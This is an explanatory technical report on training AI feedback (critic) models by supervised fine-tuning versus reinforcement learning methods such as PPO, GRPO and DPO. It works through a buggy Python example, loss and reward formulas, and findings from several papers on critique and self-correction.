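# Supervised fine-tuning versus reinforcement learning for training feedback models

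## What a feedback model is and how one is trained

A feedback model is a language model that reads a task and an attempted answer and writes a critique of the answer. A second language model, the editor, reads the critique and revises the answer. Papers often call the feedback model a critic, and the editor an actor, a generator or a task model. The two models can have different sizes and owners, which is much of the appeal. In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) trained a critic with 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, also called weights) to write critiques for GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than 200 times its size. They could send GPT-3 text and read its replies, but they treated it as fixed and trained only the critic.

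Developers have two main ways to train such a critic. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect reference critiques, written by people or by a capable model, and train the critic to imitate them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the critic writes its own critiques, the editor acts on them, and training raises the probability of the critiques that led to good revisions. The two methods can give different results because a critique may resemble a good reference and still leave the editor with a wrong answer.

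### One bug and two critiques

Chae, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *COFFEE-GYM*, a collection of data and tools for training critics of computer code, illustrate the loop with a short Python function. It should report whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero:

```python
def triples_sum_to_zero(l: list):
    for i in range(1, len(l)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(l)):
            for k in range(j + 1, len(l)):
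                if l[i] + l[j] + l[k] == 0:
                    return True
    return False
```

Python numbers the positions in a list from 0, so a loop that starts at 1 skips the first element. For the list 3, −1, −2, 7, the function returns False, although the first three numbers sum to zero. A casual test can miss this bug because the function still gives the right answer for some lists. For 7, 3, −1, −2, it correctly returns True, because the three numbers that sum to zero all come after the first position.

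A helpful critique points out that the search starts at index 1 and should start at index 0. The editor changes the first loop to `range(len(l))` and the function works. A misleading critique recommends checking in the if-statement that the three elements have different indices. The editor adds the condition `i != j and j != k and k != i` and leaves the faulty loop unchanged. The new condition has no effect because `j` always starts above `i`, and `k` above `j`, so the indices never coincide. A reader skimming the two critiques could easily approve of both, since the misleading one is fluent and names a mistake that programmers do make in this kind of function. Running the two revised functions shows that only the first critique fixed the code.

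Let $q$ be the task, $y$ the flawed answer, $c$ the critique and $y'$ the revised answer. The feedback model, with weights $\theta$, assigns a probability $p_\theta(c \mid q, y)$ to each possible critique. The editor assigns a probability $e(y' \mid q, y, c)$ to each possible revision. A reward $R(y')$ scores the revision and therefore, indirectly, the critique.

Researchers have chosen different rewards. Chae and colleagues use the share of unit tests (small checks of a program's output on a known input) that the revised code passes. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, give 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise. For alphabetizing words, Akyürek and colleagues base the reward on how few word changes separate the revised list from the correct one. The choice affects how much reward a bad critique receives. After the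 misleading critique above, the function still passes every test that does not need the first element, so the reward is partial under the first scheme and zero under the second.

### Two objectives

Supervised fine-tuning starts from a dataset $D$ of tasks, flawed answers and reference critiques $c^*$. It minimises the negative log-likelihood of the references:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,y,c^*)\sim D}\left[\log p_\theta(c^* \mid q, y)\right]$$

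A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the logarithm splits into a sum over the tokens of the reference, each predicted from the ones before it. Training adjusts the weights to make each of these tokens more probable. For summaries, Akyürek and colleagues used human-written critiques as the references. Chae and colleagues produced theirs by showing GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, a programmer's wrong submission and the same programmer's later correct one, and having it describe the difference.

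The revision objective asks for the highest expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid q,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim e(\cdot\mid q,y,c)}\left[R(y')\right]$$

The formula describes starting with a flawed answer, sampling a critique from the feedback model, sampling a revision from the editor, and scoring the revision. Xie and colleagues write the same quantity as a sum over all possible critiques, each weighted by its probability.

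The editor $e$ appears only in the second formula. If a developer swaps a strong editor for a weak one, the SFT loss and the resulting critic stay the same. The revision objective changes, since a terse hint that is enough for one editor may be useless to another. Akyürek and colleagues criticize supervised training because the reference critiques may apply generally without suiting the particular model that has to use them.

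The methods below for raising $J$ differ in how they turn scored critiques into changes to the weights. To compare them, suppose the critic writes four critiques of the zero-sum function, and the four revised functions pass 100, 40, 40 and 20 per cent of the tests.

### Rejection sampling

The simplest method keeps the best critique and imitates it. For each flawed answer the critic writes $N$ critiques $c_1, \dots, c_N$. The editor produces a revision $y'_i$ from each, and the tests score the revisions. The developer keeps the winner,

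$$\hat{c} = c_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_{i}\, R(y'_i),$$

and then runs ordinary SFT with $\hat{c}$ in place of the reference critique. In the made-up case the first critique goes into the training set and the other three go in the bin. Chae and colleagues used $N = 10$. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, reports successful uses with 10 to 30 samples or more, and warns that too few make the training biased or noisy.

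Developers can pick the best critique for each answer or the highest-scoring critiques overall, and the two rules can produce different training sets. In Lambert's five-prompt example, the overall rule takes two samples from one prompt and none from another. Applied to critiques, it would fill the training set with bugs that are easy to repair. The per-answer rule still selects a critique when all ten fail, unless the developer filters it out. As a control, Lambert suggests fine-tuning a second model on randomly chosen samples. If the model trained on samples selected by reward does no better, the reward has contributed nothing.

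### The policy gradient

Rejection sampling learns only from the winner. The policy gradient, the basis of most RL for language models, learns from all four critiques, including the bad ones. ("Policy" is the RL term for the model in training.)

Ordinary training works out how a small change in each weight would change the score, and moves the weights accordingly. Here that calculation runs into a wall, because a critique consists of discrete words, and the editor may sit behind a company's interface where nobody outside can inspect it. A short piece of algebra gets round this. For a single flawed answer, let $r(c)$ be the average reward that the editor's revisions earn after critique $c$. Then $J = \sum_c p_\theta(c \mid q,y)\, r(c)$, and the weights $\theta$ occur only in $p_\theta$. Since $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$,

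$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_c p_\theta(c \mid q,y)\, r(c)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c \mid q,y) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,y'}\left[R(y')\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c \mid q,y)\right]$$

The right-hand side is an average, so we can estimate it from samples. For each sample, we draw a critique, let the editor revise, score the result, and multiply that score by the direction in weight space that makes the critique more probable. None of these steps requires access to the editor's weights. In critic training, the editor is part of the environment, and Lambert's general derivation likewise drops the environment's dynamics because they do not depend on $\theta$.

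SFT uses the same term, $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$, but applies it to a critique from another source and always gives it a weight of one. In the policy gradient, the model writes the critique itself, and the weight depends on the reward for the resulting revision.

Raw rewards make poor weights, though. All four rewards in the example are positive, so all four critiques would get a push upwards, the worst one included. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, such as the average reward, and to use the difference, called the advantage: $A = R(y') - b$. With an average of 0.5, the four advantages are +0.5, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, and the three poor critiques now become less probable. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled critique leaves the expected gradient exactly where it was and makes the estimate less noisy. (Strictly, each critique's baseline should average the other three rewards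 and omit its own. Lambert shows that including it only rescales the advantages by a constant.)

Noise is still the main problem with the method, and it affects critics more than most models. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the two layers of randomness between the critic and its reward. An excellent critique can earn nothing because the editor botches the revision, and an empty critique can be rewarded because the editor would have found the bug anyway.

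### PPO

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a policy gradient method with restraints. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it at OpenAI for simulated robots and video games, and it later became the standard algorithm for training chatbots on human preferences. Applied to a critic, one round goes like this:

1. The current critic, with weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$, writes critiques for a batch of flawed answers.
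2. The editor revises each answer, and the reward function scores the revisions.
3. The algorithm computes an advantage $A_t$ for every token $t$ of every critique.
4. It takes several gradient steps on this one batch.
5. It discards the batch, and the updated critic writes a new one.

Step 4 saves effort, since sampling critiques and edits is expensive, but it creates a problem. After the first gradient step the critic is no longer quite the model that wrote the batch, and Schulman and colleagues found that repeated steps on the same data often caused destructively large changes. PPO therefore tracks, for each token, how far its probability has moved:

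$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{p_\theta(c_t \mid q, y, c_{<t})}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(c_t \mid q, y, c_{<t})}$$

where $c_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $t$. It then maximises the clipped objective

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\right)\right]$$

with $\varepsilon$ typically around 0.2. The clip function holds the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Take a token that had a probability of 0.10 when the critic wrote it. If its advantage is positive, training pushes the probability up until it passes 0.12. Beyond that the objective is flat, and the token contributes no further push until the next batch. If the advantage is negative, the push downwards stops below 0.08. The minimum in the formula makes the limit one-sided. When an update has moved a token the wrong way, the gradient stays on and can bring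 it back.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no restraint. These tasks differ from training a feedback model, but the size of the gap explains why hardly anyone takes several unrestrained steps on one batch.

The token-level advantages in step 3 come from a value network, usually another copy of the language model, which predicts at each token the reward that the finished critique will receive. (RL textbooks call this network "the critic", but this report uses the word differently.) In the simplest version, $A_t$ is the actual reward minus the prediction, and the network is trained to minimise the squared error of its predictions. In principle, this lets PPO give some parts of a critique more credit than others.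 If the prediction jumps when the words "start at index 0" appear, those words should get more credit than the polite opening. In practice, the prediction is hard to learn. A newer, related method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), drops the network and compares each critique's reward with the rewards of others sampled for the same answer.

One more restraint completes the method as language-model developers use it. Clipping limits each round, but many small steps can still carry a critic a long way from sensible English. So developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, $p_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the critic for moving away from it:

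$$R_{\text{total}} = R(y') - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(c \mid q,y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(c \mid q,y)}$$

The average of the logarithm over the critic's own critiques is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Akyürek and colleagues trained their critic with a penalty of this kind. Lambert notes that developers of recent reasoning models, which learn from checkable answers, often leave this penalty out.

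PPO requires a lot of computation because the critic, its frozen copy and the value network must all be running, and the editor has to produce a revision for every critique. Chae and colleagues note that using a commercial model to score each sample is expensive, which is partly why they built their own small editor.

### DPO

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, removes most of the machinery. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a model can learn from pairs of texts, one preferred to the other, with a loss about as simple as that of SFT. For critics, each pair holds a better critique $c^+$ and a worse one $c^-$ of the same answer:

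$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(c^+ \mid q,y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(c^+ \mid q,y)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(c^- \mid q,y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(c^- \mid q,y)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Each fraction divides a critique's probability under the current model by its probability under the frozen starting model. At first the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, which means the two critiques are treated as equally likely to be the better one. Training then raises the logarithm for $c^+$ relative to the other. The pairs that the critic currently ranks wrongly get the most weight, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a model's output degenerate.

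DPO needs no value network, separate reward model or explicit KL term. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the KL constraint enters implicitly through the reference model. However, the loss depends only on how much the probability of the better critique changes relative to that of the worse one. Lambert observes that DPO often lowers the probability of both texts and lowers the worse one's further, so training can reduce the loss while making the critic less likely to write the better critique than before.

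The DPO loss, like the SFT loss, doesn't include the editor, so the editor can affect training only through the choice of pairs. In one of their DPO variants, Chae and colleagues sampled ten critiques, had an editor act on each, and paired the critique that led to the best revision with the one that led to the worst. With the made-up numbers, this pairs the critique that scored 100 per cent with the one that scored 20. If a developer instead pairs critiques by how good they sound, the formula is the same but the editor has no effect on training.

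### Fixed sets and new samples

The methods differ in where their training critiques come from, and hence in when the editor has to run.

| Method | Critiques used in training | When the editor runs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | A fixed set of references | Never |
| Rejection sampling | The critic's own, sampled before each round of fine-tuning | Before each round |
| DPO | A fixed set of pairs | Before training, if revisions decide the pairs |
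| PPO and GRPO | The critic's own, new for every batch | Throughout training |

Pairs collected before training become outdated because they don't cover the new habits, some of them bad, that the critic develops as it changes. PPO exposes a bad habit in the next batch, when the revisions start to fail. Researchers have long disagreed about whether this is worth the extra work. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO for controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues, with models of up to six billion parameters. Lambert, surveying later comparisons, puts DPO and its variants "a hair behind" and adds that the data often matter far more than the algorithm. None of those comparisons involved an editor, so they provide little evidence about which method is better for training critics.

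### Why SFT comes first

Akyürek, Chae, Xie and their colleagues all run SFT before any reinforcement learning, mainly because the policy gradient can only strengthen critiques that the model already sometimes writes. If every sampled critique of an answer fails, the rewards are all equal, so their advantages relative to the average are zero and the model learns nothing from that answer. Xie and colleagues stress that the space of possible critiques is huge and that only a small fraction lead to a successful revision. They sample critiques in groups of eight. If one critique in fifty leads to a fix, a group contains at least one success about 15 per cent of the time. If one in five does, the figure is 83 per cent. SFT can move a model from the first success rate towards the second, even if the model learns only a mediocre imitation of good critiques.

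SFT also teaches the format. Xie and colleagues' critic models must write an analysis, then suggestions, then a verdict of correct or incorrect, which determines when repeated revision stops. Imitation teaches this format quickly, whereas a reward that depends only on the final code would teach it slowly, if at all.

The last reason is that the KL penalty and the DPO loss both measure distance from a reference model, $p_{\text{ref}}$, so that model should be a good one to stay close to. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model when they have it, because it is normally the model that produced the pairs. Otherwise, they fine-tune a substitute on the preferred texts alone. Either way, what the critic learned by imitation continues to influence it during later training.

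### Measuring a critic by its revisions

Most of the experiments on code report Pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt, as measured by tests. When a model makes several attempts at each problem, Pass@1 is the average share of attempts that succeed. Pass@1 after revision measures the critic and the editor together. It also shows only the net effect of the critic's feedback, which can make some solutions worse while improving others.

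The fix rate is the share of all answers that the revision turns from wrong to right. The break rate is the share of all answers that it turns from right to wrong. An answer that is right at the end either began right and stayed so, or began wrong and got fixed, hence:

$$\text{final accuracy} = \text{initial accuracy} + \text{fix rate} - \text{break rate}$$

Before any critic training, Xie and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, critique and revise its own solutions to contest problems. It began with 7.88 per cent right, fixed 2.30 per cent, broke 1.82 per cent and ended at 8.36 per cent, as the identity requires. They describe the fixed and broken rates as fractions of the initially wrong and initially right answers, but the figures add up only as shares of all answers.

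The difference matters because only 7.88 per cent of the answers were right to begin with. A break rate of 1.82 per cent therefore means that revision made nearly a quarter of the right answers wrong. It corrected about one in forty of the wrong answers.

The same critic can therefore help a weak model and hurt a strong one. Suppose a critic's advice repairs 30 per cent of wrong answers and ruins 10 per cent of right ones. A model with an initial accuracy of 20 per cent gains 24 points from revision and loses 2, while a model that starts at 80 per cent gains 6 and loses 8. To avoid that loss, a critic needs discrimination, the ability to tell whether an answer is correct, which some benchmarks don't test. HumanEvalFix, which Chae and colleagues use, consists entirely of functions with deliberate bugs. Initial accuracy is zero, so revision can't break a correct answer, and a critic that found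 fault with every program would lose no points for it.

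## Why the most likely critique need not be the most useful

The SFT loss and the revision objective often improve together, but one can improve without the other, even in a case small enough to work out by hand.

### Four critiques of one bug

In the zero-sum function from earlier, the outer loop starts at index 1 instead of 0. Suppose a critic can write only four critiques of it. For each critique, the table gives a made-up success rate for the editor after receiving it and the probabilities that two imaginary critics, A and B, assign to it.

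| Critique | Editor succeeds | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1$, the reference: "The outer loop should start at index 0." | 90% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| $c_2$, a paraphrase: "Your search skips the first element of the list." | 90% | 0 | 0.75 |
| $c_3$, the wrong index: "The outer loop should start at index 2." | 10% | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| $c_4$, a generic remark: "Check your loops." | 30% | 0.05 | 0.03 |

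The SFT loss looks only at the probability of the reference. It is $-\ln 0.50 = 0.69$ nats for critic A and $-\ln 0.20 = 1.61$ nats for critic B (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Critic A wins easily. The expected success of the revision takes in all four rows:

$$J_A = 0.50 \times 0.9 + 0 \times 0.9 + 0.45 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.3 = 0.51$$

$$J_B = 0.20 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.02 \times 0.1 + 0.03 \times 0.3 = 0.866$$

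A developer who chose by the loss would pick Critic A, which gets the function fixed 51 per cent of the time, over Critic B, which gets it fixed 87 per cent of the time. Critic A has the lower loss because it has learned the annotator's phrasing, even though it is close to guessing the index. Critic B usually makes the right point, but in words that no annotator wrote.

To see what a revision reward would do to critic A, give each critique a score $s_i$, called a logit, and let $p_i = e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$. With $r_i$ for the editor's success rate after critique $i$, expected success is $J = \sum_i p_i r_i$, and differentiating gives

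$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s_i} = p_i\,(r_i - J)$$

The update therefore changes each critique's logit by the critique's probability times its advantage over the average. The change is $0.50 \times (0.90 - 0.51) = +0.195$ for the reference, −0.1845 for the wrong index and −0.0105 for the generic remark. These changes raise expected success from 51 to about 58 per cent.

The paraphrase gets a push of exactly zero. It is as good as the reference, but critic A never samples it, so the reward never has a chance to favour it. (In a real network the critiques share weights, and training on one may raise another. Nothing in the formula guarantees it.)

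From the same starting point, an SFT step of the same size takes critic A to 68 per cent. The step raises the reference's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to that output's probability. When the reference is good, SFT can therefore improve a critic faster than reinforcement learning. For critic B, one SFT step cuts the loss from 1.61 to 0.64 nats, but expected success slips from 86.6 to 86.1 per cent, because nearly all of the update moves probability from one good wording to another.

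If SFT fitted the reference perfectly, the critic would put all its probability on it and reach 90 per cent, the most any critic can achieve here. So imitation doesn't fail just because the two objectives differ. The difference matters only if the critic fits its references imperfectly, the references are poor, or the critic faces inputs its training did not prepare it for. All three are common in practice.

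### How much a low loss guarantees

There is a theorem that connects the two objectives. Write $p^*$ for the distribution that the reference critiques come from and $p_\theta$ for the critic's own, and suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{c \sim p^*}[r(c)] - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_\theta}[r(c)]\,\right| \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(p^*, p_\theta) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta)}$$

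TV is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of critiques. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way to limit how much reward an imitator can lose. Pinsker's inequality gives the step from total variation to the square root. The KL divergence here averages over the references, and the SFT loss equals this divergence plus the entropy of the references, which training cannot change. The penalty in PPO instead averages over the critic's own critiques.

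When the divergence is zero, the critic imitates its references perfectly, and the bound implies that it gets exactly the same average reward as they do. If the references lead the editor to a fix 60 per cent of the time, the critic's feedback will too.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the divergence rises above zero, because the divergence between two distributions over texts is a sum over tokens. A divergence of 0.02 nats per token is small, about that between a fair coin and one that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Over a critique of 100 tokens it adds up to 2 nats, so the expected rewards can differ by at most $\sqrt{2/2} = 1$, which is true of any two distributions. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024), a statistics paper, lists an alternative bound, $\sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, that always stays below 1. At 2 nats it gives 0.93,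 which is hardly more useful.

A critic can be good even when the bound on its performance guarantees nothing useful. In the toy example, the bound allows critic B to fall 90 points short of its reference, but it actually falls 3.4 points short. Critic A has a tighter bound of 59 points but falls 39 points short.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study the same weakness in language models generally. They prove that, for a fixed amount of data, the divergence can grow in proportion to the length of the text, and they observed this growth in models trained on a graph reasoning task. A model with a lower loss could even have a lower chance of finding a correct answer in $N$ attempts. They propose a different measure, coverage, which measures how often the model makes a reference text at least $N$ times less probable than its source does. They show that maximum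 likelihood, the principle behind SFT, can achieve good coverage regardless of length, even when the divergence is large.

For critics, this result strengthens the case for running SFT before reinforcement learning. Critic A writes the reference critique half of the time, so a group of eight samples will almost always contain it, and training can then reward it. But a user who asks for one critique and acts on it will miss the reference critique half of the time.

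### Many good critiques and one target

Most bugs have many helpful critiques, but the dataset usually records only one. Akyürek and colleagues judge critiques by the final answer because several may lead to the same correction. SFT trains the model to favor the recorded critique over all others, without distinguishing paraphrases of it from wrong critiques.

Joshi and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can fail badly even when every demonstration is correct. One of their theorems covers a learner that spreads its probability evenly over all the answers it counts as correct. Suppose there are 20 possible critiques and two theories of which ones help. Under the true theory, 11 of them help, and under the false one, 10 do. Only one critique is on both lists, and every reference happens to be that critique. Maximum likelihood picks the false theory, however large the dataset, because the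 reference has a probability of 1/10 under the false theory and 1/11 under the true one. The critic then writes something helpful only one time in ten.

A more flexible learner could avoid this failure by putting all its probability on the recorded critique. Joshi and colleagues' companion theorem allows this flexibility and shows that the learner can still fail on new inputs. Suppose that the only right answer is always 0, and that every demonstration gives 0. A rule that accepts both 0 and 1 also fits the demonstrations, and maximum likelihood provides no reason to reject it. The learner can therefore copy the demonstrations perfectly and still answer 1 to every new question. Both theorems concern worst cases, and language models do generalise from one bug to similar bugs. The theorems therefore establish that good references do not guarantee success, but leave open how often the failure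 occurs.

They also describe an algorithm that succeeds with the same demonstrations without observing a reward, so at least in theory the failure comes from maximum likelihood and not from learning from examples. But the algorithm keeps a weight for every candidate reward function, and the number of candidates is enormous when each function is the size of a neural network.

A developer can check for this problem by sampling critiques from the trained critic, running the editor on each, and looking at those whose wording differs most from the reference. If these critiques lead to successful revisions as often as the references do, the supervised loss is penalising harmless differences in wording. A revision reward fixes this as long as the critic sometimes writes such paraphrases, because they get the same reward as the original.

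### Decisive and decorative words

Critic A's main difficulty is choosing one digit correctly. The reference and the wrong-index critique are identical up to that digit, so Critic A's loss splits into a part for the wording and a part for the digit. Critic A begins the sentence with probability 0.95 and, if it does, chooses the right digit with probability 0.53. For Critic B, these probabilities are 0.22 and 0.91.

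| | Loss on the wording | Loss on the digit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Critic B | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.61 |

Critic B is far better on the one token that decides whether the editor succeeds, and the total hides it.

SFT gives every token the same weight in the loss, but the update is larger where the model gave the token a low probability. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), which concerns models trained to copy the reasoning of other models, therefore goes slightly too far in criticizing SFT for giving "identical updates" to empty filler and to crucial logical steps. For critic B, the low-probability part is the wording, so most of the update goes toward the wording, which is worse than identical updates would be. Chae and colleagues print critiques from an SFT model that look plausible but contain unnecessary points that might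 confuse an editor. These critiques fit this explanation, but a few examples can't show what caused the padding.

We can directly test whether the loss tracks usefulness by changing one decisive token in a reference critique, such as a line number or a comparison sign, and measuring both the loss and the editor's success. If success falls sharply while the loss barely changes, the loss is a poor guide to how useful a critique is.

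The revision reward handles this by averaging. GRPO gives every token of a critique the same advantage, so in any single sample the filler gets as much credit as the digit. Over many samples, the shared wording appears in both successes and failures, so its updates nearly cancel. In critic A's update, the net effect is +0.01 on the wording and 0.19 on the digit. Averaging works but takes many samples, and it takes more when a critique is long and only a few of its words matter.

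### References written with hindsight

Annotators who write reference critiques often have information that the critic will lack. Chae and colleagues gave their annotator model the corrected program, so it didn't need to find the bug. Xie and colleagues gave theirs hints from running the code, then removed the hints before SFT.

Call the hidden information $h$. The references come from $p^*(c \mid q, y, h)$, while the critic sees only the task $q$ and the flawed answer $y$. The critic with the lowest possible loss is then the average of the annotator over everything that $h$ might have been:

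$$p_\theta(c \mid q, y) = \mathbb{E}_{h \mid q, y}\left[\,p^*(c \mid q, y, h)\,\right]$$

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives this result for a student model that learns from a copy of itself that is given the solution. Some loss remains that further training of the student alone cannot remove, and the paper calls it the privileged imitation gap.

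Suppose that, from what a critic can see, a program has a 60 per cent chance of having a faulty loop and a 40 per cent chance of having a faulty comparison. The annotator has seen the correction and always names the right fault. The ideal imitator blames the loop 60 per cent of the time and the comparison 40 per cent of the time, so it is right in $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52$ per cent of cases, and its average loss stays at 0.67 nats or above however long it trains. Always blaming the loop would be right in 60 per cent of cases. A critique that names both possible faults and tells the editor how to check them might be more useful still, but no reference critique does this because the annotator was never in doubt.

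The task and the program together usually contain enough information to identify the bug, but a critic without the skill to find it is in the same position as one without that information.

Experiments on models that solve problems suggest that the effect can be large. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* tested a model with 1.7 billion parameters on partial solutions taken from failed attempts. The teacher, which could see the reference solution, recovered a correct answer in 77 per cent of cases, compared with 37 per cent for the student. With an unrelated reference, the teacher's rate fell to 32 per cent, so its advantage came from the content of the solution, which the student would never have. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) concludes from work on competition mathematics that a good solver with hidden information can be a bad teacher.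 One of its examples is the phrase "go back to the private reasoning DAG", which refers to a solution outline supplied only to the teacher. A critic with the same habit would write "unlike the correct solution, your code…" when it had no correct solution to compare with. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this research, remarks that a teacher who already knows the answer "stops hesitating", and describes an experiment in which hidden information lowered the scores of reasoning models by up to 17 per cent in relative terms.

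None of these studies trained a critic. Hindsight also makes the references accurate, and Xie and colleagues credit their hints with a substantial gain in discrimination. A clean experiment would be to train two critics, one on references written with the solution in view and one on references written without it, and compare the revisions their critiques lead to. An easier check is to show the trained critic the hidden information and measure how much its critiques improve.

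Training with a revision reward stops the critic from guessing each bug in proportion to its probability. Blaming the loop is rewarded 60 per cent of the time and blaming the comparison 40 per cent, so training moves the critic towards blaming the loop, or towards a critique that covers both if the critic ever samples one. The reward doesn't show which bug a particular program has. Training may make the critic better at finding bugs, but until it does, the uncertainty remains and a good critique has to express it.

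### Practice errors and real errors

A critic can learn its reference critiques well and then be given mistakes of a different kind. For their sorting task, Akyürek and colleagues used a script to reorder, replace, add, repeat or remove words in correctly sorted lists, and to attach a matching critique to each list. GPT-3's own mistakes may differ from these scripted ones, and the researchers think this mismatch explains why a supervised critic's advice made the lists worse.

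In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) used SFT on pairs of wrong and right solutions to train Gemini 1.5 Flash to answer a mathematics problem and then correct its own answer. During training, they measured the correction rate on first attempts by the initial model, which had also supplied the training data, and on first attempts by the current model. The rate rose on the initial model's attempts and fell substantially on the current model's. The rise also appeared on validation problems, so the model had learned something general about correcting the initial model's mistakes, but the skill did not carry over to its own.

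SFT was still better than no training. The untrained model's accuracy fell from 52.6 to 41.4 per cent when it revised its answers, while the SFT model's rose from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent. Much of this improvement came from leaving answers unchanged. When Kumar and colleagues added training pairs in which both attempts were correct, revision no longer changed whether any answer was correct, and accuracy stayed at 55.0 per cent.

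In their setup one model is both critic and editor, so its mistakes change as it learns. If the editor is frozen, its mistakes don't change, and the mismatch arises only if the flawed answers in the dataset came from somewhere else, such as a script, human programmers or another model. The same test applies, which is to compare the critic's score on held-out errors from the training source with its score on errors the editor really made.

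Changing the reward alone does not fix this. Reinforcement learning on damaged lists would train a critic to critique damaged lists very well, but not necessarily the editor's own mistakes. The remedy is to collect flawed answers from the editor that the critic will work with, and SFT can use those as well as reinforcement learning can. After PPO with a revision reward, Chae and colleagues' critic was still slightly weak on one type of bug, wrong values. They suspect this is because the human mistakes in their training data differed from the bugs planted in the benchmark.

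### References that suit another editor

A perfect imitator's critiques are as useful as its references, and that usefulness depends on which model uses them. Chae and colleagues gave the same correct critiques to several editor models. GPT-4-Turbo then produced a working program 53.0 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5-Turbo 43.4 per cent, and DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters, 36.0 per cent. Much of the difference is due to programming skill, since GPT-4-Turbo still succeeded 51.8 per cent of the time when given misleading critiques. Receiving correct critiques instead of misleading ones raised its success rate by about one percentage point, compared with ten for GPT-3.5-Turbo and seven for DeepSeek-Coder.

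This cause is the easiest to check because it requires no training. The developer gives the references to the intended editor and counts the successes. If the trained critic already does as well as the references, closer imitation will not help, and progress has to come from better references or from a reward. If the critic does much worse, the references are not what limits it. In Akyürek and colleagues' sorting task, for example, the reference critiques raised the share of perfectly sorted lists from 63.7 to 75.9 per cent, so they were not the reason the supervised critic failed.

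A revision reward computed with the intended editor directly addresses the problem of unsuitable references. Filtering the references addresses it partly. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a small open model draft critiques of answers to school mathematics problems, and kept for SFT only those whose revisions were correct. The editor's revisions thus determine which references are kept, but the critic still only imitates those references. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen critiques that were never in the dataset. Xie and colleagues used it to train a critic with Qwen2.5-Coder as the editor and found that the critic also improved GPT-4o's programs, although reinforcement learning might be expected to produce a critic that works with only one editor.

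## Sorting lists and revising plans: a supervised critic that made answers worse

RL4F (Reinforcement Learning for Feedback), which Akyürek and colleagues presented at a computational linguistics conference in July 2023, was an early attempt to train a critic on the quality of another model's revisions. On one of its three tasks, sorting words alphabetically, advice from a supervised critic cut the share of correct lists from 63.7 to 38.9 per cent. After further training with PPO, the critic's advice brought the share to 66.1 per cent. The supervised critic clearly made answers worse, but the benefit of PPO is less clear, because PPO also trained on different data and a one-line instruction with no critique worked almost exactly as well as the PPO critic.

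### Two precursors

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) used SFT to train OpenAI models to find flaws in summaries. The models learned to imitate critiques that human labelers had written of model-written summaries. Labelers who could see eight model critiques while checking a summary came up with about 50 per cent more critiques than labelers working alone.

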